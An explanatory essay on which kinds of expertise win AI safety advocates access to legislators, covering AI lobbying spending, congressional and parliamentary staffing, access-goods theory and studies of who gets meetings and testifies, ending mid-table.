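# What kinds of expertise win AI safety advocates access to legislators

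## Access to legislators and the groups that seek it on AI

Lobbying is the effort of companies, associations and campaign groups to shape what lawmakers and officials decide. Since 2023, artificial intelligence has become one of the most heavily lobbied subjects in Washington. Safety advocates are groups that seek rules mainly to reduce severe risks from advanced AI, including catastrophic risk (mass casualties, loss of human control over AI, or human extinction). Industry groups are AI developers, their investors and the associations that lobby for them. Both compete for the time of the legislators who write rules for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) and of the staff who advise them.

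### Access and influence

Access is a group's direct contact with a legislator or staff member, such as a meeting, an invitation to testify at a hearing or a place in a drafting process. Influence is a change in what a legislator does, or in what a law says, that would not have happened without the group. Political scientists often study access because they can count it from calendars, witness lists and registers of meetings. Influence is harder to measure because a researcher would have to know what the legislator would have done otherwise. Legislators also tend to meet people they already agree with, so a member who votes for a safety bill after six meetings with safety advocates may have already intended to vote for it.

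A group must get access to a legislator's office before it can persuade the legislator directly or help write a bill. Access doesn't guarantee influence, since staff sometimes take meetings out of courtesy or to learn what an opponent will argue. A group can also influence a legislator it has never met, through press coverage or the threat of losing an election.

Writers on lobbying often conflate access with influence. *American tech lobby spends more in Brussels than any individual EU firm* (Kitson, 2026) opens with the claim that American technology companies have more influence in Brussels than European ones, citing a *Financial Times* analysis, but the figures that follow are for meetings and spending. Google, Apple and Amazon each meet officials of the European Parliament and Commission more often than any single European company does, which is good evidence of access but doesn't show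 whether those meetings changed any EU law.

### How few staff legislators have

Legislators grant access partly because they are short of help. Access-goods theory, which treats lobbying as an exchange of information for access, starts from that shortage. A member of the US House of Representatives may employ up to 18 permanent staff and four others. Petersen (2023), in *House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023*, counted the names in the House telephone directory and found an average of 15 people per office, 8.4 of them in Washington and the rest in the member's district. The Washington staff handle the member's schedule and press as well as every subject on which the House votes.

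Committees, which do much of the detailed work on bills, have lost more staff than personal offices have. House committee staff fell from 1,891 in 1977 to 1,170 in 2023. The support agencies that give Congress neutral analysis and audits have also shrunk. Noveck (2025) told a House committee that these agencies' expertise had declined by 45 percent since the mid-1970s. In the 1990s Congress abolished its Office of Technology Assessment, which had produced some 750 reports for committees over 23 years. A team in the Government Accountability Office, the congressional audit agency, took on the office's mission in 2019 and has since grown from 49 people to more than 100, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*. Kevin Kosar, who studies Congress at the American Enterprise Institute, told Transformer that the team is "better than nothing" but not a full replacement.

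The share of senior staff who were "very satisfied" with the nonpartisan expertise available inside the legislative branch rose by 20 points between 2022 and 2023, according to the Congressional Management Foundation's *State of the Congress 2024* (2024). That gain may not have lasted. First Branch Forecast's *When Interns Become Infrastructure* reports that House staffing began to decline again in 2025, and that offices are hiring more interns while the number of permanent junior posts falls.

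Few of the people who remain know much about AI. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that trains congressional staff on AI policy, told Transformer that staff members come to him knowing only that their boss "wants to do something on AI". Wilson (2026), who also trains staff on Capitol Hill, told House appropriators that people in every session say they feel behind and overwhelmed. Wilson was describing the use of AI tools in the office, which is a different skill from regulating them, but someone who has barely used the technology will struggle to judge what a developer says about it.

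State legislators have far fewer staff than members of Congress. State Innovation Exchange's *The State of State Legislatures* gives 4.4 staff per state legislator and 36.7 per member of Congress. Both figures include all legislative staff, so they are not comparable with Petersen's 15 per personal office. In part-time legislatures the figure is 1.7, and a 2014 table from the Montana Legislature lists one full-time assistant for every two legislators in Arizona. Yet state legislators introduced 1,346 AI bills across 48 states in 2026, by Transformer's count. California and New York, which both enacted frontier AI laws in 2025, employ more legislative staff than any other state, according to a 2021 census by the National Conference of State Legislatures. Their wealth and the presence of AI companies could explain those laws as well as staffing does.

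In Britain IPSA, the authority that funds MPs' offices, sets each staffing budget to cover five full-time employees. García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, found that MPs had three to five staff in practice, many of them occupied with constituents' problems, and that some members of the House of Lords had no dedicated staff. García Martínez briefed the 70-odd parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025 for ControlAI, a campaign group that warns of extinction risk, and judged that 80 to 85 percent of them were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly through occasional use of chatbots. This is an advocate's impression, but those who accepted a briefing were probably more interested in AI than their colleagues, so average familiarity across Parliament may well be lower.

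### The groups on each side

The safety advocates in Washington include the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the organisation behind a 2023 statement on extinction risk that the heads of the leading AI companies signed. Americans for Responsible Innovation, co-founded by the former congressman Brad Carson, and the Alliance for Secure AI Action also work there. Encode, which began as a youth movement, lobbies in Washington and in the states. In 2025 it was an official sponsor of California's frontier AI bill, along with the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. ControlAI began in London, where the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, advises government on extreme risks. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, and The Future Society have worked in Brussels on the EU's AI rules.

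These groups agree on less than their common label suggests. Some want developers to publish their safety plans and submit to testing, while ControlAI asks lawmakers to acknowledge publicly that AI could cause human extinction. The industry is divided too. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic, a developer, lobbied on AI safety standards, export controls and cybersecurity in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic has a commercial stake in the rules it asks for, so it belongs among the industry groups even where it wants more regulation than its competitors do.

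Industry has far more lobbyists working on AI than other groups do. Tanglis and O'Grady (2026), in *Generative Influence*, a study for the consumer group Public Citizen, searched federal lobbying disclosures for mentions of AI, data centers and autonomous vehicles. They found that 3,570 lobbyists, 26 percent of all federal lobbyists, worked on at least one of these in 2025, up from 1,332 (11 percent) in 2022. Because one lobbyist may serve several clients, they also counted every pairing of a lobbyist with a client. Companies and their trade associations accounted for 5,016 of the 6,110 pairings (82 percent). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had 91 lobbyists on AI issues, Microsoft 63, Meta 55, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, a large investor in AI, 42. The 30 largest clients were all corporate.

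The remaining 18 percent covers unions, universities and all kinds of advocacy groups, so the safety advocates' share must be smaller. The corporate share overstates the number of people working against frontier AI rules because it includes hospitals, retailers and banks, as well as opponents of the AI developers. The Recording Industry Association of America, for example, wants stronger copyright protection against AI companies and paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025. *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026) also describes start-ups that hire lobbyists to sell AI tools to the government, not to influence regulation.

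Some spending figures cover only what clients pay outside lobbying firms for work that touches on AI. Firms earned almost $130 million from such work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*, and more than $53 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Oprysko. Other figures cover everything a company spends on federal lobbying, whatever the subject. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports that Meta spent $26.29 million in 2025, more than any other company in any industry, and that Amazon spent $17.89 million. OpenAI and Anthropic spent a combined $6 million that year, according to Transformer.

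Lobbying spending by the two frontier developers has since grown faster. Anthropic spent $1.6 million and OpenAI $1 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), and their combined total reached $3.17 million in the second (Stan, *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*, 2026). In the third quarter, the two companies and the chip-maker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million, 61 percent more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Meta alone spent $5.9 million that quarter (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026). Separately, AI companies, executives and investors put over $180 million into campaigns before the 2026 midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026).

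Kitson reports that Amazon and Meta each spend close to €10 million a year on lobbying in Brussels, Apple €8 million and Microsoft €7 million. These sums cover lobbying on competition and privacy law as well as AI. The Dutch publication Emerce counted meetings with the European Commission between 2025 and September 2026 and found an average of 5.5 per American company and 2.4 per European one. Excluding American groups with a European registered address, such as Google and Meta, American companies had 1.6 times as many meetings on average as European ones. OpenAI and Anthropic were among the American companies with the most meetings.

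### What lobbying records leave out

American lobbying filings record payments and topics, but not which legislators or staff a lobbyist met or how the fee was divided among the topics. *Feeling the Elephant*, by cainhillier, examines a Microsoft filing from late 2024 that covers a $60,000 payment to one firm. The filing lists topics ranging from AI and cloud computing to privacy and government surveillance, without indicating which of them took up the lobbyists' time. Keyword searches for "safety" are also hard to interpret, because in these filings the word can refer to protecting children online or to controlling misaligned AI.

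Much of the activity does not appear in lobbying filings. Tanglis and O'Grady warn that their search misses a company that lobbied on data centers but wrote "energy infrastructure" on the form. Bloomberg Government reports that Forbes Tate Partners advises TurbineOne, a defence AI company, on its AI message but is not registered to lobby for it, so the fees stay private.

Published totals also disagree. For 2025, *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports $13.10 million for Google's parent company, while Transformer reports $16.5 million for Google. Oprysko's $53 million was a 36 percent rise on a year earlier, which implies about $39 million for the first quarter of 2025. But Bloomberg Government described $37.2 million in the fourth quarter of that year as a record, so the two tallies cannot use the same definitions. The upward trend is reliable because every count shows it, but small differences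 between companies or quarters deserve little weight.

Even a complete total would measure lobbying effort rather than access. Tanglis and O'Grady write that the surge in lobbyists "has effectively throttled federal regulation of AI", but their data show only that the surge took place while Congress passed no major AI law. The EU's published lists of meetings come closer to measuring access. Britain's statutory register covers only consultants who lobby ministers and the most senior civil servants, so it omits the briefings that ControlAI's own employees gave to ordinary parliamentarians. The only evidence for those briefings is the group's own account.

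### The rules at stake

The groups are contending over a small number of laws and proposals:

- The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has since August 2025 placed duties on the providers of general-purpose AI models, and a code of practice sets out how they can comply.
- California's SB 1047 would have required safety plans for the largest models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.
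- California's SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, makes large developers publish their approach to catastrophic risk and report serious incidents.
- New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties.
- The Great American AI Act is a draft of nearly 270 pages on governing frontier models, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026.
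- An executive order that President Trump signed in December 2025 seeks to stop states from regulating AI themselves.
- In Britain, ministers said in July 2024 that they would seek legislation on the developers of the most powerful models.

Safety advocates cannot match the AI industry's lobbyists or money, so the first question is which kinds of information still win them access to legislators. The second is whether talking about catastrophe reduces their influence once they have a legislator's attention. AI companies also know things about their own models that legislators and advocates can neither find out nor check, and the third question is how this advantage affects the rules.

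## How information is exchanged for access

Access-goods theory comes from research on business lobbying in Brussels. In *Corporate Lobbying in the European Union* (2002), Bouwen proposed that EU institutions give access in return for different kinds of information because they do different jobs. The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts laws. The European Parliament, elected by voters in each country, and the Council of Ministers, which represents national governments, amend the drafts and vote on them. Bouwen then tested the idea in *A Comparative Study of Business Lobbying in the European Parliament* (2002) by questioning the officials and politicians whom lobbyists approach.

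### The three access goods

Bouwen starts from resource dependence, a theory of organisations that Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik published in 1978. No organisation produces everything it needs, so each has to deal with whoever controls what it lacks. It responds most to whoever controls its critical resource, the one it can least do without. Companies that lobby need access to the officials who write the rules. Officials need information, and the Commission in particular has too few staff and too little money to gather it all. Lobbying is therefore a trade, and officials have their own reasons to seek out lobbyists.

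Access goods are what a group can supply in return for access. In Bouwen's theory they are always information, and there are three of them. Bouwen illustrates each with the rules on how much capital a bank must hold:

- Expert knowledge, or technical information, is the understanding of a market that officials need in order to write workable rules. Barclays can explain how the capital rules operate in a commercial bank.
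- Information about the European encompassing interest tells officials what a whole sector wants across the EU. The European Banking Federation can report what its members want from the capital rules.
- Information about the domestic encompassing interest does the same for one country. The Belgian Bankers Association can speak for banks in Belgium.

An interest is more encompassing when more of the interested parties helped formulate it. A trade association's position is more encompassing than a single bank's because the association's members had to settle their differences first. The term describes how a group arrived at its position, not how many people the position would benefit.

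The goods a group can supply depend on what kind of organisation it is. A large company works in the market every day and has one chain of command, so it supplies technical information well and quickly. A "national champion", a large company with a national strategy, can also speak to a limited extent for the domestic interest. Associations have fewer resources than big companies and cover more subjects, and Bouwen reports a common view in Brussels that their staff are "industrial civil servants" without much expertise. Their strength is conveying a sector's consensus. A European association gathers the views of national associations, which have already gathered those of their member companies, but these three layers make it slow to answer. Consultants have no interest of their own to represent and mostly pass on what their clients know.

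Each institution's demand for access goods depends on its part in making law. The Commission writes the first draft, which takes much expertise, so technical information is its critical good. Information about the European interest comes second, because the Commission tries to move governments beyond the minimum they would agree on by themselves. It has little use for information about domestic interests until it needs a compromise with the Council or Parliament. Parliament ranks technical information last because the Commission has already worked out the technical detail by the time a proposal arrives. Its members have to judge whether the proposal is good for Europe as a whole, and they also want to know what people at home think, since they face re-election there. The Council gives priority to information about the domestic interest.

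Bouwen uses resource dependence to predict that the most access goes to the group that can supply the critical good in the greatest quantity and quality and with the least delay. Supply and demand alone would predict only that every group gets some access, since most groups can supply a little of every good and every institution wants a little of each. Under Bouwen's rule, companies should have the most access to the Commission, European associations to Parliament, and national associations and national champions to the Council. A company that officials consult constantly while they draft a law should therefore have less access than the associations once the draft reaches Parliament.

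### The test in financial services

Bouwen chose EU financial services because the Commission had proposed many laws in that field since 1998 and lobbying had grown with them. Bouwen used 63 interviews to develop the theory and another 63, held in 2000 and 2001, to test it. The test interviews covered 27 members of the European Parliament (MEPs) from its economic committee, 22 Commission officials who worked on financial services law, and 14 attachés who negotiated on financial services for their national governments. Chief assistants stood in for four of the MEPs. Bouwen questioned the people who receive lobbyists because lobbyists rarely know how much access their rivals get.

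Each person ranked European associations, national associations, individual companies and consultants by how useful and how regular their contacts with each were. Two of the 27 MEPs gave no ranking. The table below shows how the other 25 answered, and its last column adds up their answers, with four points for a first place, three for a second, two for a third and one for a fourth.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Points |
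|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European associations | 12 | 9 | 3 | 1 | 82 |
| National associations | 9 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 81 |
| Individual companies | 4 | 2 | 13 | 6 | 54 |
| Consultants | 0 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 33 |

European associations, for example, score 12 × 4 + 9 × 3 + 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 82 on a scale from 25 to 100.

This scoring treats the gap between first and second place as equal to the gap between third and fourth, which may be wrong. Bouwen therefore also split each ranking into pairwise comparisons. European associations ranked above national associations for 13 of the 25 MEPs, above companies for 20 and above consultants for 24. A standard statistical method converts such proportions into distances on a scale, so that a 13 to 12 split gives a very small distance and a 24 to 1 split a large one. With consultants set at zero, companies scored 0.80, national associations 1.69 and European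 associations 1.71.

The order matches the prediction, but the two kinds of association are practically tied. Bouwen, who published the Parliament case separately in 2004, called their similar access surprising. The large gap lies between groups that represent many companies and those that represent one. The results for all three institutions were:

| Institution | Information it should want, most wanted first | Predicted order of access | Order found, with scale values |
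|---|---|---|---|
| Commission | Technical, European interest, domestic interest | Companies, European associations, national associations | European associations 2.16, companies 1.80, national associations 1.12, consultants 0 |
| Parliament | European interest, domestic interest, technical | European associations, national associations, companies | European associations 1.71, national associations 1.69, companies 0.80, consultants 0 |
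| Council | Domestic interest, European interest, technical | National associations and national champions, European associations, other companies | National associations 1.91, companies 1.46, European associations 0.10, consultants 0 |

The prediction for the Commission failed. Fifteen of the 22 officials named European associations as their first contact and only six named companies, although technical information was supposed to be what the Commission needed most. Bouwen argues that the theory underestimated how much officials want to know the common position of a sector. That is plausible, but the explanation came after the result, and a theory is hard to refute if its assumptions about what an institution needs can be revised whenever the ranking comes out wrong. A simpler possibility is that officials may have been following policy, since the Commission had formally recognised European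 federations as its preferred partners in 1993, as Bouwen mentions in a footnote.

A weaker version of the prediction held. When the officials' rankings are split into pairs, companies rank above the other kind of lobbyist in 45 of 66 comparisons at the Commission and 29 of 75 in Parliament. Companies do better with the Commission officials who draft laws than with the members of Parliament who amend them, though they do not come first with either group.

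In the months after a new Commission took office in December 2024, nearly 37 percent of its meetings were with companies and almost 30 percent with business associations, according to Euronews (2025). These shares seem to fit Bouwen's prediction, but there are far more companies than associations, so they don't show whom officials prefer. The most frequent visitors were European farmers, with 34 meetings, followed by two associations, the European Automobile Manufacturers Association and BusinessEurope, with 29 each. This ranking is closer to what Bouwen found than to what Bouwen predicted.

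Bouwen recorded who had contact with whom and inferred from each organisation's type what information it had provided, without observing the exchange itself. MEPs might prefer associations because of what associations know, or because meeting a representative body is easier to defend in public than meeting one bank. The rankings are consistent with both explanations, and they come from a single sector about 25 years ago.

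### Why a legislator believes a lobbyist

An access good is useful only if the recipient believes it, and Bouwen's theory does not explain why anyone would. A lobbyist who wants a bill passed will claim that voters support it whether or not they do. If lying carries no penalty and nobody checks, honest and dishonest lobbyists make the same claim, so the legislator learns nothing from it.

David Austen-Smith and John Wright built a model of lobbying in 1992, which Rasmusen (1993) summarises in *Lobbying When the Decisionmaker Can Acquire Independent Information*. A legislator has to choose whichever of two policies will win re-election. Two opposing lobbyists can each find out how much voters support both policies, and the legislator sees whether they have done so. Each lobbyist then decides whether to lobby. The legislator can check their claims, and a lobbyist caught lying is penalised.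 Austen-Smith and Wright concluded that lobbying on average brings decisions closer to what voters want, though with some mistakes.

Sloof (1997), in *Competitive lobbying for a legislator's vote*, corrected an earlier model of two groups lobbying a legislator, which had wrongly assumed that an informed lobbyist also sends an informative message. The model's main result survived the correction. Often only one group lobbies, usually the one that starts at a disadvantage, and the favoured group lobbies mainly to counter it. The earlier conclusion that legislators decide better when the groups have more at stake needed qualifying, because higher stakes can also make the correct decision less likely.

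Rasmusen's own model has one lobbyist and no penalty for lying. The only deterrent is that a legislator who checks a false claim will reject it, wasting the lobbyist's effort. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 60 percent chance that voters prefer the status quo. The legislator loses 100 units by voting the wrong way and 20 by checking the lobbyist's claim. The lobbyist knows what voters prefer but wants the change regardless, gains 40 if it passes, and spends 10 to lobby.

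Neither complete honesty nor constant lying is stable here. If the lobbyist never bluffed, the legislator would stop checking, and bluffing would then pay. If the lobbyist always bluffed, the legislator would always check. In the equilibrium Rasmusen derives, the lobbyist always lobbies when voters do want the change. When they don't, the lobbyist bluffs with a probability of

(1 − *p*) × *c* ÷ (*p* × (*L* − *c*)),

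where *p* is the chance that voters prefer things as they are, *c* the cost of checking and *L* the cost of a wrong vote. With the figures above this is 0.4 × 20 ÷ (0.6 × 80), or one in six.

Voters want 40 of every 100 bills of this kind. The lobbyist pushes for all 40 and for 10 of the other 60, so 10 of the lobbyist's 50 claims are false. If the legislator trusts a claim without checking it, there is a one-in-five chance of losing 100. That is an expected loss of 20, the same as the cost of a check. The legislator checks three claims in four, so a bluff has a one-in-four chance of winning 40. The expected gain of 10 just covers the cost of lobbying. Of the 10 bluffs, 2.5 succeed on average.

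If the cost of checking doubles to 40 units, the lobbyist bluffs on about 27 of the 60 bills that voters don't want, two claims in five are false, and the number of wrong votes rises from 2.5 to nearly 7. Once a check costs more than half as much as a wrong vote, the legislator no longer reliably acts on an unchecked claim. Rasmusen finds that the legislator may then ignore lobbying altogether or follow it only some of the time. In both models the hidden fact is what voters want, but the same reasoning should apply to a hidden technical fact, such as what an AI model can do or what a safety test costs to run. Offices with little time and little knowledge of AI find such claims hard to check.

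In this model, lobbying can help or hurt voters, depending on how much it would cost the legislator to find out the truth without a lobbyist. If it would cost less than 40 units, the legislator would investigate and make no mistakes, so voters lose when the legislator relies on a lobbyist instead. If it would cost more than 40, a legislator without lobbyists would leave things as they are and be wrong on 40 bills in 100. Because so few of their staff know the subject, most offices are probably in this second position on AI, where even an occasionally dishonest lobbyist improves their decisions.

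Several things besides a direct check can make a message credible. *Exploiting Information Power*, a draft textbook chapter on lobbying, treats verifiable facts as the most obvious, but warns that a true report may still leave out whatever didn't suit its sponsor. Reputation also helps, because a lobbyist who will be back next year with another request has more to lose from a lie than one who will never return. Rasmusen notes that this works only if the legislator eventually discovers the truth or checks now and then. Legislators may be unable to check a forecast of catastrophe for years, so a safety group will have to earn its reputation on smaller claims that staff can confirm within months.

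Advice that goes against the adviser's known leanings is informative too. When an AI company opposes a rule, a legislator learns little, because companies usually oppose rules that bind them. A company that asks for a stricter rule on itself gives the legislator better evidence, unless the rule would hurt its rivals more. Safety groups can use the same effect by saying plainly when a safety bill is badly designed. The chapter's fourth method is the costly signal, an action so expensive or unpleasant that only someone sincere would take it. According to the chapter, these signals are of limited use in private meetings and more useful in letters and marches, where the effort shows how much people care.

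Lobbyists cannot exchange information for access when they and the legislator want opposite things, since the legislator should then disregard everything they volunteer. A safety group and a sceptical legislator have to share some goal, such as avoiding a scandal over a law that fails, before they can exchange information.

### The scheme applied to AI groups

Bouwen tested the theory only on business lobbying, and wrote that it would be interesting to investigate whether it could help explain non-business interests. Applying it to safety advocates is therefore an inference, as is applying it to the United States.

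The available evidence on non-business groups in Brussels consists of meeting counts. Transparency International EU's *Who really has the EU's ear* reports that NGOs (non-governmental organisations) make up 27 percent of the groups on the EU's lobby register, and companies and business associations 47 percent. Transparency International EU's *New data, more corporate access* reports that only 16 percent of the new Commission's meetings were with civil society, and only three NGOs were among the 20 organisations with the most meetings. The imbalance was greater on the AI Act, where the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory found that 86 percent of meetings with high-level Commission officials were with corporate interests.

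Bouwen's theory would predict this if NGOs know less about markets than companies do, but other explanations are possible. The Good Lobby's *Who gets access to the EU Commission* reports that NGOs' share of meetings with Commission cabinets, the commissioners' personal offices, fell from 22 percent in the previous term to 16 percent in 2025. The Commission drafted laws in both terms, so its legislative role cannot explain the fall. The Good Lobby attributes it to a shift in priorities from climate policy to competitiveness. Officials seem to want information most from groups whose subject is already on their agenda, and a theory that derives their demand for information from formal powers does not account for this.

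A US congressional committee combines the work of the Commission and the Parliament. It can write its own bills, so it needs technical information as the Commission does, and its members answer to voters in particular states and districts, so they also need to know what those voters want, as MEPs do. Which kind of information matters most probably depends on the stage. Staff drafting a technical bill such as the Great American AI Act need people who understand AI models, while members deciding how to vote need to know how their constituents will react. Austen-Smith and Wright treated the legislator as one person, but Austen-Smith also modelled a committee that proposes a bill and a House that accepts or rejects it, with a lobbyist who can approach both.

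The table below sets out what each kind of group could offer.

| | Commission (drafts) | European Parliament (amends and votes) | US committee that writes its own bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | Strong. It knows its own models, safeguards and costs, and officials find its claims hard to check. | Weak by itself, because it speaks for one company. Stronger when members write technical provisions of their own. | Strong on technical questions, and on jobs and investment where it has sites. |
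| Trade association | Strong if its members agree. It supplies a common position but less technical detail. | Strongest of the three, for the same reason. | Fairly strong. It can report what member companies in many districts want. |
| Safety group | Moderate. It understands risks and tests but has little inside knowledge of companies. | Moderate as a coalition with members in many countries, weak as a small expert body. | Moderate. It can help staff who have no experts of their own, but has little to say about most districts. |

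AI companies probably gain more from the Commission's need for expertise than banks did, since much of what officials want to know about a frontier model exists only inside the company that built it. Commission-appointed experts drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI with comments from about 1,000 participants. Euronews (2025) reported that two campaign groups had concluded that technology companies had better access to the process than others. CircleID's *Researchers Warn EU AI Rules Are Deepening Reliance on Big Tech* describes a 2026 study which argues that the companies are subject to the EU's AI rules and also involved in putting them into practice.

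The theory's assumption that Parliament has little interest in technical information is the part that fits AI worst. Corporate Europe Observatory notes that Parliament itself introduced requirements for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Members who add new technical provisions need the same information as other drafters. A safety group with technical knowledge should therefore get further with an MEP who is writing an amendment than with one who is only deciding how to vote.

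Trade associations are valuable to officials because they can present a position their members agree on. This may be harder in AI than it was for the European Banking Federation, because AI developers disagree openly about regulation. An association that also represents companies that buy AI systems has to reconcile their interests as well. If it cannot, it has little to offer beyond a vague common position, and officials have more reason to deal with the developers individually.

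The hardest good for safety groups to supply is an encompassing interest. Even if preventing a catastrophe is in everyone's interest, a position that a dozen staff worked out in one office isn't encompassing in Bouwen's sense, because almost none of the people it is meant to protect were involved. A coalition of unions, churches, professional bodies and parents' groups that had negotiated a common position on frontier AI would come much closer, but it would lose some of the speed and precision of a small expert group, as Bouwen's associations do.

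Bouwen's list may also be too short for advocates, because groups can bring an office more than information. *Understanding influence in informational lobbying* (Awad, 2024) draws examples from 91 emails that interest groups sent to the Dutch permanent representative to the EU. Awad argues that when a group sends text for the recipient to copy and paste, models of legislative subsidy describe this lobbying better than models of persuasion. In the subsidy model of Hall and Deardorff (2006), lobbyists do free work for legislators who already share their aims.

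## Which information wins access and influence in lobbying studies

Bouwen inferred what lobbyists told officials from the kind of organisation they worked for. Later researchers have measured more of the exchange, including which groups officials meet, whom committees invite to testify, how often groups cite evidence or public opinion, and what legislators do after a briefing. Some found that technical information wins access or influence, while others credit publicity, personal contacts or a good story. These findings seem to conflict partly because the researchers measured different kinds of success, from a click on an emailed link to a change in policy.

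### Who gets a meeting

Since 2014 the European Commission has published records of its most senior officials' meetings with lobbyists. *Lobbying the executive branch* (Albareda, Saz-Carranza and colleagues, 2022) uses these records to identify 3,359 business groups and NGOs that met at least one such official between November 2014 and February 2021. It distinguishes between commissioners, who set the political direction, political advisers in the commissioners' cabinets, and directors general, the career civil servants who head the departments that draft laws.

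The hypothesis was that directors general would favour business, because these officials need technical information and work out of public view. Commissioners would favour NGOs, because commissioners have to appear open to the whole of society and NGOs gain publicity from the meetings. Advisers would treat the two alike.

| Officials | Groups that met them | Business share of those groups | Predicted chance of a meeting, NGO | Predicted chance of a meeting, business |
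|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directors general | 1,017 | 76.3% | 23.5% | 33.3% |
| Advisers | 2,659 | 70.6% | 75.5% | 80.9% |
| Commissioners | 1,869 | 69.7% | 55.4% | 55.8% |

The predicted chances account for a group's resources, the number of policy fields it works in, its years on the EU's lobby register and several other traits. Only the expectation about directors general held. Advisers favoured business by about five points, and commissioners favoured neither side. Albareda and colleagues suggest that companies may reach commissioners discreetly through advisers, which lets commissioners keep their own meetings balanced. The records are consistent with this explanation but can't confirm it, because they don't show who asked for a meeting or what was said.

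The finding of balanced access to commissioners covers only groups that had already met someone at the top of the Commission, and business made up 69 percent of those. Among all 10,243 groups on the register, business had better access at every level. The analysis also counts a single meeting as access, so it treats a company with 30 meetings the same as an NGO with one.

For a safety group, the widest gap in access is to the officials who run the drafting departments, where technical information should count most. Organizations that had sat on a Commission expert group were more likely to have met a director general. Joining one may therefore help researchers gain access, although the Commission probably appoints people it already trusts.

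Group type is a poor measure of the information a group provides, because an NGO may employ scientists and a company may send officials only complaints. *Informational Lobbying Strategies and Interest Group Access in the European Union* instead uses groups' own reports, from interviews and an online survey of eleven types of interest group. The study concluded that how a group delivered its information predicted access better than the type of information did. It also found that public events and media campaigns were very important, though many researchers had dismissed them as ways to reach officials.

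A survey taken at one time can't show whether hosting events leads to access or follows from it. A well-known group gets meetings and also draws people to its events, so the events may reflect its standing more than they add to it. An event can itself be a form of access when an official comes to speak or listen. Even so, the result is a reason for expert groups not to assume that people will read a sound report without promotion.

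### Whom congressional committees invite

*How Are Politicians Informed?*, by Ban, Park and You, sorts the 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 congressional committee hearings held between 1960 and 2018 into 18 types, based on the organisations they came from. Federal officials made up 25 percent, companies 9 percent, think tanks and universities 8 percent, non-profits 7.5 percent and trade associations 6.5 percent. The committee's chair has the final say on most invitations, though the minority party may call its own witnesses on at least one day of hearings.

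House committees invited relatively more federal officials, researchers and companies to hearings with no bill attached than to hearings on a specific bill. Hearings on a bill had more witnesses in total, from a wider range of organisations, and relatively more from labour unions, trade associations and membership associations. These differences hold within the same committee, subject and period.

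Ban and colleagues attribute these findings to what the committee chair wants. A chair who has not yet taken a position is free to learn about a subject. A chair with a bill needs to know which groups will support it and wants witnesses who help make the case. The pattern supports applying Bouwen's theory to US committees separately at each stage of the legislative process.

A safety group's access therefore depends partly on how a committee sees it. Think tanks and universities did better at hearings held before there was a bill. Non-profits did not do significantly better at those hearings or at hearings on a bill, so a campaign group can't count on the same early access as a research institute.

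Ban and colleagues counted words associated with analysis in House testimony from 1997 to 2016 to check whether a witness's organisation indicates what kind of information the witness brings. Federal officials and researchers used the highest proportion of these words, while religious groups and citizens without an organisation used the lowest. The gap between officials and citizens was about 32 words in an average testimony of 1,923. This gap is small, and a word count can't distinguish sound analysis from poor analysis, so the finding gives only modest support to the idea that researchers are invited for their analysis.

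Party politics also affects who testifies. When the president's party does not control the House, federal officials' share of witnesses falls by 2.6 percentage points, and the share from think tanks and universities rises by about two points, from an average of 9.3 percent. Chairs apparently replace experts who answer to the other party's president with outside experts. If this pattern holds, independent AI researchers should have more chances to testify under divided government. In a later book, *Hearings on the Hill*, Ban, Park and You argue that close competition for control of government gives party leaders and interest groups opportunities to steer what legislators hear.

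Congress did not replace its in-house experts with outside ones after it closed the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. Ban and colleagues compared the two House committees that had relied most on the office (Energy and Commerce, and Science, Space and Technology) with the others before and after the closure. The share of witnesses from think tanks and universities at those two committees fell by at least 24 percent relative to the rest. Committees seem to have needed knowledgeable staff to find outside experts and judge between them. The estimate is rough because only two committees were affected and Congress cut committee staff in the same year.

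Invitations to testify at hearings have also become scarcer. The House heard 29,665 witnesses in 1977 and 1978, and Congress now hears about a fifth as many as it did at that peak. An invitation clearly counts as access, but it's weak evidence of influence, since chairs also use hearings to promote positions they already hold.

### Who gets the outcome they want

In *Speaking for the People?*, Flöthe (2019) examined which kind of information is associated with lobbying success, using 50 policy proposals in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. The proposals included a third runway at Heathrow and a smoking ban in Dutch restaurants. Newspapers, official records and interviews with civil servants showed which advocates had been active on each proposal. Flöthe invited 1,410 advocates to an online survey, and 380 (27 percent) answered all the questions needed for the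 analysis.

Respondents rated their own impact on the decision from 1 (none) to 11 (extremely high). They also rated how often they had used six kinds of argument, from 1 (never) to 5 (very often). The score for technical information averages the ratings for scientific evidence, whether the policy would work, its economic impact and its fit with existing law. The score for information on public preferences averages the ratings for public support and for fairness or moral principles.

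With other traits held constant, each extra step on technical information was associated with self-rated influence 1.03 points higher, and each extra step on public preferences with a rating 0.43 points lower. Ratings averaged 5.6 and typically varied by almost three points around that, so the first effect is moderate and the second small. The table shows how the estimates change depending on which variables the model includes.

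| What the model includes | Technical information | Public preferences |
|---|---|---|
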